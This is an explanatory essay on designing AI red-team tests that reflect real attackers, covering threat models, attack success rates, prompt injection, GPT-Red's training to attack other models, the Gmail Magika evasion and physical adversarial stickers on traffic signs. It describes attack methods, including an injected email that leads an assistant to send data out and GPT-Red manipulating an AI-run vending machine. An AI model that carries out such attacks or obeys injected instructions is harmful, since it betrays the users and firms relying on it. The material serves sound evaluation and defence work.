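# Making AI red-team results reflect what real attackers could achieve

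## What a red-team result says, and two ways it misleads

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it, or by using it as an attacker would. Companies have long hired people to break into their computer networks and report how they got in. AI developers adopted the practice much later. The major laboratories now publish safety evaluations before they release a new model, and regulators have begun to base decisions on them, as Kaur notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026).

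The term "red teaming" has no settled meaning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), define it as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, including the risk of misuse, often by adversarial methods. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a field with no agreement on scope, structure or criteria, and some suspicion that the exercise can be more for show than for protection. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, define red teaming by its imitation of an adversary. On that view, a test doesn't measure what a real adversary could do if the tester has advantages no adversary has, or tries less hard than an adversary would.

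### Attacks on a model and attacks with one

Some red teams treat the AI system as the target. The oldest attack of this kind uses an adversarial example, an input altered so that a machine-learning model makes a mistake. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition, and black and white stickers that keep a classifier from recognizing a road sign. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives the example of a company's AI assistant that can send email and open private files. An outsider writes to the company, and when the assistant reads the message, instructions buried in it direct the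 assistant to send company data back to the outsider.

A red-team result also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, such as its architecture and parameters, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between and may, for instance, know the architecture but not the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues justify white-box tests as a way to expose a system to the worst-case adversary, and call black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have.

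Other red teams treat the model as the attacker's tool against another target, such as a company's network or, in the gravest case, a population that someone wants to harm with a biological weapon. The important measure here is uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the other resources they have. Developers limit misuse of a deployed model with safeguards such as refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans. A jailbreak gets around some of these, so it is often the first step for someone who wants a model's help with a crime.

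A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for attack and defence exercises. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, builds its ranges from machines, services and vulnerabilities arranged as a chain of steps for the attacker. An active defender is a person or program that watches a network and responds to an attack under way. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. To make progress on a range, a model needs a harness, the software around it that gives it tools and memory and lets it take repeated steps. Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model's best performance on a task, through prompts, tools and the harness. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* says that without elicitation, testers underestimate what a model can do.

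### Four claims inside one number

Many red-team reports give an attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals the testers judge they met within a stated number of attempts. If the rate is 40 percent, a reader might interpret it as any of four claims.

- The attack is possible. Somebody, with some amount of help, can make it work.
- A given attacker could do it, with the knowledge, access and money that this attacker has.
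- Someone would try it, rather than something easier or nothing at all.
- Success would cause a certain amount of harm.

The 40 percent figure supports the claim that an attack is possible. It supports the claim about a given attacker only if the testers reproduced that attacker's situation. It is not evidence about whether anyone would try the attack or how much harm would follow.

To reproduce an attacker's situation, testers first have to write a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, and what knowledge, access and resources they have. For CSET, the threat model also defines which tests are in scope and what counts as a harmful output. Kaur points out that the success rate depends on the model, the elicitation, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling, so changing any of the last four changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

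Risk assessors in computer security drew these distinctions well before language models arrived. The chain in NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* starts with a threat source that has some capability, intent and choice of target. That source may or may not start an attack, which is one likelihood. The attack then meets the system's vulnerabilities and its security controls, and may or may not have an effect, which is another. Risk combines the overall likelihood with the size of the impact. In the simplest arithmetic,

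expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

A red team estimates the middle term under the conditions of its own test. If its estimate is 0.9 but the true value for a real attacker is 0.09, the expected harm will be ten times too large even if the other two terms are correct.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, apply the same reasoning to hacking with language models. They object that many papers present a completed benchmark task as direct evidence of risk. They argue that whether criminals adopt a capability depends on whether it cuts costs, lets an operation grow, requires little skill and gets past existing defences. The harm, they say, depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new attacks feasible, and whether it lets people attack who previously could not.

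Lukošiūtė and Swanda's running example is phishing email. Language models write it cheaply and fluently, which looks alarming on a benchmark, but writing is a small part of a phishing operation, which also needs infrastructure and expertise. The FBI's count of reported phishing did not rise notably in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. In early 2025, Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated another use, chat assistants that answer attackers' technical questions, as only a moderate risk. Models have become far stronger since, so that rating is out of date, but their way of dividing up the problem does not depend on it.

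### An inflated danger and a missed one

Suppose a bank screens payments with a machine-learning model. It hires a red team and, to save time, gives the team the model's parameters and a copy to run offline. The team computes which details of a fraudulent payment to alter, tries thousands of variants and gets 94 of 100 test frauds past the screen. The board reads "94 percent attack success" and prepares to scrap the system. But a real fraudster would have seen only "approved" or "declined", and the bank freezes an account after three declines. The team found a real weakness in the model, but we still don't know whether a fraudster could exploit it, because no fraudster would have the team's access unless the model leaked.

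Testers can also overstate a danger by overlooking an easier way to achieve the same end. Sinha and colleagues relay a criticism of jailbreak research that a jailbreak gives an attacker very little if a web search turns up the same forbidden text. They trace the problem to a habit of testing the model alone. A review they cite covered 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the AI papers reported scanning the wider system or analysing its vulnerabilities, and none of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. Real attackers go for the weakest part of a system, whether or not it is an AI component.

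The opposite error, understating what an attacker could do, takes less work. To find out whether its new model could help someone break into a network, a software company might have an employee spend an afternoon typing requests into the chat window. If the model refuses most of them and the code it does supply fails to run, the company might announce that it found no meaningful capability. But a criminal would reword the refused requests, put the model in a harness where it could run its code, read the error messages and try again, and leave it running all weekend.

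There is good evidence that such shortcuts matter. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) points out that testers learn little about what a model can do when it refuses one particular prompt. AISI, working with the company Irregular, found higher success rates on hacking tasks with larger computing budgets. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar history in machine-learning security, in which researchers published defences they had tested only against fairly weak attackers, and others then broke those defences with stronger attacks.

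A red team's equipment can be wrong for the attacker it imitates, as well as too weak. CSET compares the problem to testing a bank vault. A team imitating a cat burglar needs lockpicks and rope, while one imitating a con artist needs the staff's personnel files. If the bank is worried about con artists but gives the team lockpicks, the team fails to open the vault and the bank overestimates its security.

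Even a diligent test can miss a danger that seldom shows itself, and Kaur works out by how much. Take two hypotheses: the model produces harmful output at a rate p, or at half that rate. If testers send n independent prompts and see no harm, the odds in favour of the worse hypothesis change by the factor

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

AdvBench, a public benchmark, has 520 prompts. With that many prompts and a p of one in a hundred, the factor is about 0.07, so a clean result is strongly reassuring. With a p of one in a thousand, the factor is 0.77, and a clean result should hardly change a reader's mind. For a p below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts do not halve the odds. A company can therefore run a standard benchmark honestly, get a clean result, and still know almost nothing about a rare catastrophic output.

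### Upper-bound and representative tests

Testers can avoid both errors without making every test realistic. An upper-bound test removes obstacles to find the most that anyone could achieve, while a representative test keeps the obstacles that a specified kind of attacker would face. The hypothetical bank paid for a respectable upper-bound test but interpreted it as a representative one.

An upper-bound test is most informative when the attack fails. If a capable team with access to the model's parameters, unlimited attempts and no monitoring cannot get a fraud through, a fraudster with fewer advantages is unlikely to succeed. This holds only if the team tried hard to elicit the model's capabilities. Such a test also suits irreversible decisions, such as publishing a model's parameters. The developer cannot fix the copies after release, and attackers have years to find better methods.

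A representative test is most informative when the attack succeeds, because the tester can then identify a kind of person who could carry it out now. A failed attack is reassuring only about that kind of attacker, since someone with more money or patience might still succeed.

Many tests overstate what a real attacker could do in some ways and understate it in others, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, shows how to label such a test. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human an estimated 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. This was easier than a real break-in because the model started with access to the network, the range had no active defenders, and setting off an alert carried no penalty. But AISI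 also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still rising at the cap, so an attacker willing to spend more might have done better.

AISI therefore described the model as "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks once it has access, and declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives a similar label to results on a harder range. The testers had the models' cyber safeguards switched off and warned that the results do not describe public deployment.

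### Habits of three fields

Researchers in machine-learning security usually restrain their imagined attacker by bounding the change to an input. For an image x and a wrong label t, the classic attack on a model f searches for the smallest change δ that produces the wrong label:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = t.

The size ‖δ‖ may be the number of pixels that differ (the L0 norm), the straight-line distance between the two images (L2) or the largest change to any one pixel (L∞). People don't notice a small enough change, so the bound on ‖δ‖ is used as a proxy for stealth. It also makes results exact and easy to compare across defences. But it doesn't account for whether an attacker could alter the pixels or would mind if a person noticed. Lukošiūtė and Swanda could find hardly any documented harm from such attacks after a decade of research into them.

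In cybersecurity, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each software flaw a score from 0 to 10. Part of the score reflects how hard the flaw is to exploit, including whether the attacker needs existing privileges on the system and whether a user has to do something, such as open a file (Sophos, *Prioritizing patching*). The other part reflects the damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the flawed system and others beyond it. The score does not measure how likely an attack is, and NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk", though people often use it as one.

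Misuse evaluations measure what a model adds to a malicious person's capabilities. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three methods. Automated assessments test the model on fixed questions, such as a set of 322 by PhD-level virologists about practical laboratory know-how. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model themselves. Human uplift trials compare people who have the model with a control group who do not. In a March 2026 trial, a team from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley gave biosecurity knowledge tasks to novices who had several leading models and to novices who had only ordinary internet search. This control group addresses the web-search objection to jailbreak research. The trial is still far from a real attack, because the volunteers were not terrorists and answered questions about biology rather than working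 in a laboratory.

### The order of work

The designer of a realistic test has to make decisions in a certain order, because early choices limit later ones. The tester first chooses which attacker to imitate, then sets the conditions: the physical objects the attack has to work on, the network it has to cross, and the defenders who might notice it. The tester then gives the stand-in attacker the skill, tools and model access that the real one would have, sets a budget of time, money and attempts, and decides in advance what will count as success. The tester can then rate the severity and likelihood of the resulting finding, use the rating to estimate risk, and check that estimate against attacks that have actually happened. Someone judging another person's test can go through the same steps and ask what the tester assumed at each one.

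## Choosing which attacker to imitate

The hypothetical bank from the previous section could face a stranger with stolen account details or a clerk in its own fraud department. The clerk, unlike the stranger, knows which payments the model flags. Testers learn little about one from a test built around the other, so they have to pick an attacker and describe that attacker precisely enough to constrain the test.

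Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, note that threat models in machine-learning research usually cover the attacker's knowledge, capabilities and goal. Grosse and colleagues would add cost, because people attack only when they expect to gain more than they spend. A description that a red team can follow needs still more detail. For the bank's stranger it might look like this:

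| Part of the threat model | Entry for the fraudster | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Move €5,000 out of stolen accounts | Counts a success only when the money leaves |
| Knowledge | Published payment limits, nothing about the model | Withholds parameters and training data |
| Access | Ten stolen accounts and the public payment page | Supplies ten test accounts and no other way in |
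| Skill | Years of card fraud, no machine learning | Hires fraud specialists |
| Money | €2,000 | Charges the team for everything it buys |
| Time | Two weeks | Stops the test after two weeks |
| Tolerance for being caught | Will lose accounts, won't risk being identified | Ends the attempt if the bank traces a person |

An entry is precise enough if someone reading the log of an attempt could tell whether the team broke it, which is possible with "ten accounts" but not with "a sophisticated attacker". The entries also limit each other. Because the bank allows three declines per account, a team with ten accounts can have at most 30 declined payments.

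The goal in the table is to get money, and fooling the model is only a means to it. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that a threat model should describe an attack on the whole system, because real attackers want more than to evade a model. The attacker's tolerance for being caught is easy to forget, but it greatly affects a test. A ransomware gang announces itself once it has locked the victim's files, while a spy may abandon an operation rather than set off an alarm.

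### Fixing what the attacker knows

Machine-learning researchers mostly choose an attacker by level of knowledge: white-box, grey-box or black-box. This makes their experiments easy to repeat, because two laboratories can give their attackers the same information about the model. But the level of knowledge doesn't determine how rich, skilled or patient the attacker is. A white-box attacker could be a student who downloaded an open model or an intelligence service that stole a closed one.

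In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris rated how plausible each level of attacker knowledge is for different attacks on an average company. They rated evasion, the use of adversarial examples, as realistic for black-box and grey-box attackers but impractical for white-box attackers, because anyone with that much access usually has an easier way to do the damage. For instance, someone able to alter a hospital scan unnoticed could more easily alter the patient's record. The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, though they also cite an experiment in which attacks that always succeeded with full knowledge of the model succeeded at most a third of the time when the attacker's knowledge had realistic gaps.

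### Starting from known groups

Financial regulators in Europe use intelligence about real groups to choose which attackers to imitate. In 2018, the European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), a framework for such tests. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires this kind of test for the financial firms that authorities select, normally at least once every three years. The Act calls it threat-led penetration testing, and the EU published detailed rules for it in June 2025. A test runs as follows.

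1. The firm appoints a small control team and keeps the test secret from the rest of its staff. The control team lists the functions the firm cannot do without, such as payments, and the systems behind them. The authority approves this scope.
2. A threat intelligence provider researches the firm as an attacker would. It identifies groups with the motive and ability to attack, and writes scenarios based on their known methods.
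3. The control team selects at least three scenarios. At most one of them may be an invented, forward-looking threat.
4. The testers carry out the scenarios against the firm's live systems for at least 12 weeks. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a working account.
5. Testers and defenders go back over the attack together, and the firm writes a plan to fix what they found.

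This method's main advantage is that someone has to justify the choice of attacker with evidence. Its design also almost guarantees a representative test, at least until the first leg-up. After that, the result shows what the group could do if it obtained the account some other way. The weakness is that intelligence describes the past. A bank that has just installed an AI assistant will find few records of groups attacking one, and a provider who relies only on records will leave the assistant out. The invented scenario partly makes up for this.

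### Starting from resources

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND, examines how well a developer must protect a model's parameters from thieves. Many of the thieves it considers don't publicise their methods, so the report instead defines attackers by what they can spend on one operation, with a rough upper limit for each of five "operational capacity" levels.

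| Level | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states on a top priority | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

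Skill and equipment increase with budget. An OC2 attacker has some hacking infrastructure of their own, while OC4 and OC5 attackers can use a state's resources, including legal cover. The bank's fraudster, with €2,000 and two weeks, is at OC2.

Unlike the label "black-box" or the name of a criminal group, the levels give a tester numbers to copy. A company can hire people to match an attacker up to OC2, and perhaps OC3, but nobody can imitate an OC5 attacker by hiring 1,000 people for several years. A tester worried about such an attacker has to run an upper-bound test, giving the team whatever a billion dollars would probably have bought. The levels also don't show whether anyone with those resources wants to attack. A tester can combine the methods, using threat intelligence to pick a group, a RAND level to set its budget and a knowledge level to decide what it sees.

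### Do real attackers compute gradients?

A gradient shows how much a model's output would shift if each part of the input changed slightly. An attacker can use it to find the changes that will fool the model fastest, but computing it requires the model's parameters or a good imitation of the model. Much academic work on adversarial examples assumes an attacker who can do this. At a research seminar in July 2022, people from industry repeatedly objected that "real attackers guess", and Apruzzese and colleagues set out to check whether this was true.

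The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company that uses a deep learning detector to spot phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 phishing pages, which human experts had to sort out. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers found tricks that have been known for decades among a small subset of the others.

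Another of their cases, Facebook's spam defence, suggests why a phisher or spammer might not bother with gradients. The defence has several layers, each mixing machine learning with other methods. The early layers block attacks that rely on sending many trial messages. Deep learning is used mostly in the last layer, which few messages reach. Because the verdict reflects several layers and arrives with a delay, a spammer can't easily learn how any one model classified a message.

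The third case concerns the effort an attack takes, which researchers usually measure in queries to the model. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. But the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so the number of queries is a poor guide to which attack took more human time. Both teams relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on machine-learning attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human labour.

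Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that real attackers subvert these systems with simple tactics. Their evidence supports this for the attackers they could see, but their phishing sample consists of pages that made the detector unsure. A well-made adversarial page would leave the detector confident and wrong, so it might never reach the experts. In their presentation, the researchers answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this and adds no new data.

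### How much access outsiders have

A tester can ask how many systems would allow these attacks, whether or not anyone has used them. Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems in industry. They asked what an outsider, rather than an employee or a client, could reach. Only 4.1 percent described a system open to white-box evasion, which requires that the attacker can see the model. Without that requirement, the share rose to 34.6 percent.

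Of the respondents, 36.5 percent allowed outsiders no queries, 15.6 percent allowed fewer than 100, and about as many set no limit. Eight of the eleven black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8 percent of respondents reported a limit in that range. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often too generous to the attacker. The mismatch is smaller than the 4.8 percent suggests, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where the limit is higher or absent, and those systems made up another 24 percent of the answers. The research attacks are unrealistic mainly for systems that allow a few dozen queries, where only two of the eleven would work.

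The survey has some gaps for anyone choosing an attacker to imitate today. Respondents reported only the access they knew about, and real attackers find other ways in. Grosse and colleagues also didn't send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the figures are a poor guide to language-model products. When asked how likely they were to notice an attack, respondents gave answers that clustered so evenly around the middle of the scale that the researchers couldn't use them, so testers can't use the survey to estimate an attacker's risk of being caught.

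### Eight supposedly real attacks

Raff and colleagues examined eight attacks that others had presented as real or practical. Most came from a public catalogue kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. They looked for reasons to doubt each threat. The attacker might have had an easier route or might not have got what they wanted, or ordinary security measures might have stopped the attack. They also noted which attacks had happened only in a laboratory, which ones researchers had run on real products without malice, and which ones outsiders had reported to the company so it could fix the flaw.

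Several attacks are unrealistic because a real attacker would gain nothing from them. Researchers printed a sticker that defeats face recognition when worn on a hat, but a strange sticker draws attention to someone who wants to avoid it. Other researchers copied a commercial translation model for one pair of languages. The whole product covers more than 100 languages, so a thief who wanted all of it would have to repeat the work over 5,000 times and would do better to build a translator from scratch.

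In the clearest crime on the list, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes, not a computed change to an input, to get past face recognition at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Raff and colleagues think that fingerprints or in-person registration would have prevented much of this. They found one case, an antivirus program, where hardening the model itself was one of the few workable defences. The program was sold to home users, so anyone could take a copy apart.

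They also work out when it pays to harden a model. Suppose the ordinary model is right with probability A, a share p of its inputs are attacks that always fool it, and a hardened model is fooled no more often by attacks than by ordinary inputs but gives up an amount z of accuracy. If every error costs the same, hardening pays when

z < A × p.

With A at 95 percent and p at 1 percent, the hardened model has to stay above 94.05 percent accuracy, which few hardened models would manage. Raff and colleagues infer that most companies shouldn't build a hardened model. But p and the cost of an error both depend on who attacks. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, the hardened model could lose up to about 48 percentage points of accuracy and still be worthwhile by the same comparison. Raff and colleagues accept that governments, banks and companies whose models go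 into other firms' products face a higher risk.

### An attack on Gmail's file sorter

Gmail's malware detection is the strongest counterexample to the claim that real attackers guess. Gmail uses a small model called Magika to identify the type of an attached file and send it to a scanner that specialises in that type. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, attacked Magika with Gmail's permission. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another type of file, the PDF goes to the wrong scanner, and the attacker doesn't have to fool the right one, which is much harder. Google had published Magika, and Gmail ran it with the same parameters, so attackers could get white-box knowledge, which Raff and colleagues call impractical for most attackers, by downloading the model for free.

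Nasr and colleagues began with 1,130 files, ten from each of the 113 types that Magika recognised. When they ignored whether a file would still work afterwards, changing five bytes fooled Magika 90 percent of the time. They then required files in seven common formats to keep working, and had to change 13 bytes to reach the same success rate.

Those percentages are only for fooling the sorter. Nasr and colleagues tested Gmail's whole defence with a single proof of concept, a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed. They also had to remove the file's extension, which could make a victim less likely to open it. Gmail delivered the file to a second account they controlled.

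Nasr and colleagues also measured how much the attack depended on knowing the model. If Google kept its own parameters private and published a retrained copy, an attacker working from the copy succeeded 35 percent of the time with ten changed bytes, compared with about 90 percent when the attacker had Google's own parameters. Google then deployed a stronger defence, which scrambles the input with a secret key before passing it to the model. Against this defence, an attacker who trained 512 imitation models and changed 50 bytes succeeded 20 percent of the time. Nasr and colleagues warn that the number of changed bytes is a poor measure of effort, since nothing stops a malware author from changing more.

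They agree with Apruzzese and colleagues that such attacks are rarely the easiest option, and they do not report any criminal using this one. But if victims seldom notice the attack, the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that criminals don't use it. If victims detect and report one such attack in 100, there is a 61 percent chance that fifty attacks would all go unreported. Attackers may also not have needed gradients yet. Raff and colleagues expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the easiest way in as companies fix their ordinary weaknesses. A tester with a limited budget should probably try the simple tricks first, then add computed attacks wherever the attacker could get hold of the model or a closely related one.

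### A worked example: GPT-Red

OpenAI trained GPT-Red to attack other models, mainly through prompt injection. GPT-Red learns by trial and reward, so a loosely written threat model would fail quickly, because the easiest way to earn the reward would be to alter something no real attacker could reach. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues therefore wrote limits that software can enforce (*GPT-Red*, 2026).

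GPT-Red is allowed to change one piece of material that an outsider could plausibly have written. If the defending model is searching the web, GPT-Red may replace a single search result. If the defender is making slides, GPT-Red may alter a few inessential files, such as downloaded market reports. In an email task, it may rewrite the body of a message. It may not change privileged files, including the one where a user keeps standing instructions for the assistant. It also may not change how the tools work, since an attacker might control part of a web page but not the search tool that retrieves it.

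In each round, the training software first chooses a task, a place to insert the attack and a goal, such as getting the defender to send simulated private data to an outside address. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries versions of it on the defender and submits one. The software then checks whether the submission is valid. It may require the text to match the tool's usual output format or stay under a certain length. Some checks are ordinary code and others use a language model as judge. An invalid attack gets no reward. If the attack is valid, the software inserts it, lets the defender continue and checks whether GPT-Red achieved its goal.

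Some rules deal with less obvious ways to cheat. When GPT-Red replaces a document with an image, the image has to preserve the facts the user asked for, so that the defender can still complete the user's task. In jailbreak training, the software rejects requests that already contain the forbidden material and merely ask for a translation, because the answer would give the attacker nothing new.

The rules about what GPT-Red may alter are realistic, but in other respects it has the advantages of an upper-bound test. It sees the user's latest message and the original version of whatever it replaces. After a trial it often sees the probabilities that the defender assigned to each token, and sometimes a full record of what the defender did. Someone who plants text on a web page would usually see none of this. The number of trials is limited, but there is no penalty for using them, and a failed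 trial never alerts anyone. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that one of their evaluations overstates how often real attackers would succeed, because it leaves out the protections around a deployed model. GPT-Red still succeeded in fewer than 4 percent of attempts against GPT-5.6 in that evaluation, which is good evidence that this model resists this kind of attack.

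Wallace and colleagues came closer to a real attack by having GPT-Red target an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. They gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulation to practise on, then had it attack the working machine. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the machine order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

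GPT-Red beat human red-teamers on scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest, but Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it never considers. In training, the software decides where each of GPT-Red's attacks goes, whereas a human attacker who gets nowhere with an email can try a calendar invitation or telephone the help desk.

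## Testing attacks as real objects under real conditions

A threat model may allow the attacker to put a sticker on a stop sign, but many tests of such attacks use no physical sticker. The tester changes pixel values in a stored image and feeds the image straight to the model. A real attacker has to print the sticker and fix it to the sign. An approaching car then films it from a changing distance and angle, in whatever light there is. Any of these steps can spoil a pattern that relies on small differences in colour.

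Attacks on security software have a similar problem. A program that looks for malware or hostile traffic usually reduces each file or connection to a row of measurements, called features, such as its size or duration. A tester can easily edit that row, but an attacker has to produce a file that still runs, or traffic that still does its damage, with measurements that match the edited row, which is sometimes impossible.

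### The dispute over stop signs

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed altered photographs, took pictures of the prints with a phone, and found that many still fooled a classifier. But they held the phone roughly square to the page, whereas a car approaches a road sign from far away and to one side.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, tested whether distance affects how well an attack works. They photographed real stop signs from a car, altered the pictures with three standard attack methods and printed them on A4 paper. They then photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, equivalent to a few metres from a full-size sign, and ran YOLO, a widely used program that finds and labels objects in pictures, on the new photographs. With the method that worked best at close range, YOLO found 29 percent of the altered signs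 and 65 percent of the unaltered ones at 0.5 metres. At 1.5 metres it found 27 percent of the altered signs and 28 percent of the unaltered ones, so the attack had almost no effect.

Lu and colleagues concluded that a car would misread such a sign only briefly and would make the right decision most of the time, but their evidence was fairly weak. YOLO missed 72 percent of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, which left little room for an attack to reduce detection further. Distance also didn't always weaken the attack. Some signs had been altered to fool a different model, and their coarser pattern worked better from further away. Most importantly, the attack methods didn't take distance into account. Lu and colleagues acknowledged this by asking whether anyone could construct a pattern that works under most viewing conditions.

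Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that it was possible. Let x be the original image, x′ the altered one and y the wrong label that the attacker wants. Let t be a random change in viewing conditions, such as a rotation, a zoom or dimmer light. The attacker looks for the x′ that maximises

average over t of [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ].

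P(y | t(x′)) is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label after the change t, so the first term is high when the attack still works after that change. The distance d measures how different the altered and original images look under the same conditions, and λ sets how much that difference counts against the attack. An ordinary attack optimises x′ for a single view, but this method draws a new batch of random views at every step and moves x′ in the average of the directions that would improve it for each view. For a solid object, t also includes rendering the object from a random position. Athalye and colleagues added random errors in lighting, camera noise and printer colours.

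Researchers 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern meant to make a classifier label it a rifle, and photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave some other wrong label in 16 and was right in two. They also gave a baseball a pattern meant to make the classifier label it an espresso. The classifier did so in 59 of 100 photographs and correctly labelled it a baseball in ten.

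Athalye and colleagues showed that changes in viewpoint don't reliably defeat attacks, but they didn't show that a car was in danger. They had white-box access to a classifier, which only has to name what is in a picture, whereas a car needs a detector, which also has to find the object. In December 2017, three of the four people who had seen no need to worry, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, made physical objects that fooled detectors. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* reports that this took large changes to the objects. Athalye and colleagues had also found that a wider range of viewing conditions generally requires a larger change, which a passer-by is more likely to notice.

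A tester who tries only patterns optimised for a single view will underestimate a competent attacker. Testing a pattern only under the conditions the attacker optimised it for risks the opposite mistake, overestimating the attack. A pattern optimised for daylight, for instance, should also be tested under headlights at night.

### Stickers against cars on sale

For years, researchers mostly tested traffic sign attacks on academic models. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars that recognise traffic signs and show them to the driver. All were 2023 or 2024 models from leading brands in the United States. To protect the manufacturers, Wang and colleagues list five car models, including a Tesla Model 3 and a Toyota Camry, without disclosing which four they tested.

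Wang and colleagues tried three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, which use stickers to hide a sign from a detector. An outsider can't see the model inside a commercial car, so they computed each sticker on a public model and hoped it would also work on the car. They used two public models and two signs, a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. Not every car recognises both signs, which left 30 combinations of attack, model, sign and car. They tested each combination in three drives on the roof of a car park, at 5 mph on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

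| Car | Signs it recognises | Combinations tried | Combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 6 | 0 |
| C2 | Stop and speed limit | 12 | 2 (both on the stop sign) |
| C3 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 |
| C4 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 |

The overall success rate was 6.67 percent. In the original papers, the same attacks had succeeded 51.6 percent of the time on average when researchers moved them from one model to another. The earlier rates also predicted poorly which attacks would work. FTE had the highest earlier rate, 89.8 percent, and its inventors had fooled a commercial car with it, but it failed in all ten combinations here. RP2 had the lowest, 18.9 percent, yet one version hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. The only other success was an SIB attack, which also worked in all three runs.

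The danger to any one car can differ greatly from the 6.67 percent average. Someone who wants to harm the driver of a C2 and knows which sticker works on it has a reliable attack, but the same sticker at a busy junction will fool only some of the cars that pass. Three runs are also too few to rule out an attack that works occasionally. A sticker that worked half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight, so some of the 28 failed combinations might succeed on another day.

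### Cars that keep a sign in memory

Wang and colleagues think that the cars' memory explains part of the gap. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, removed the sign, waited for up to a minute and then drove past where it had been. C2, C3 and C4, but not C1, behaved as if the sign were still there. Ordinary frame-to-frame object tracking typically holds a detection for less than three seconds. These three cars kept it until they had passed the sign's position, a design that Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization.

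Memory makes it harder to hide a sign, because the car needs to detect it only once. It makes a fake sign easier to plant for the same reason. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a car gets ten independent views of a sign. If a sticker hides the sign in each view with probability 0.9, it hides the sign throughout with probability

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

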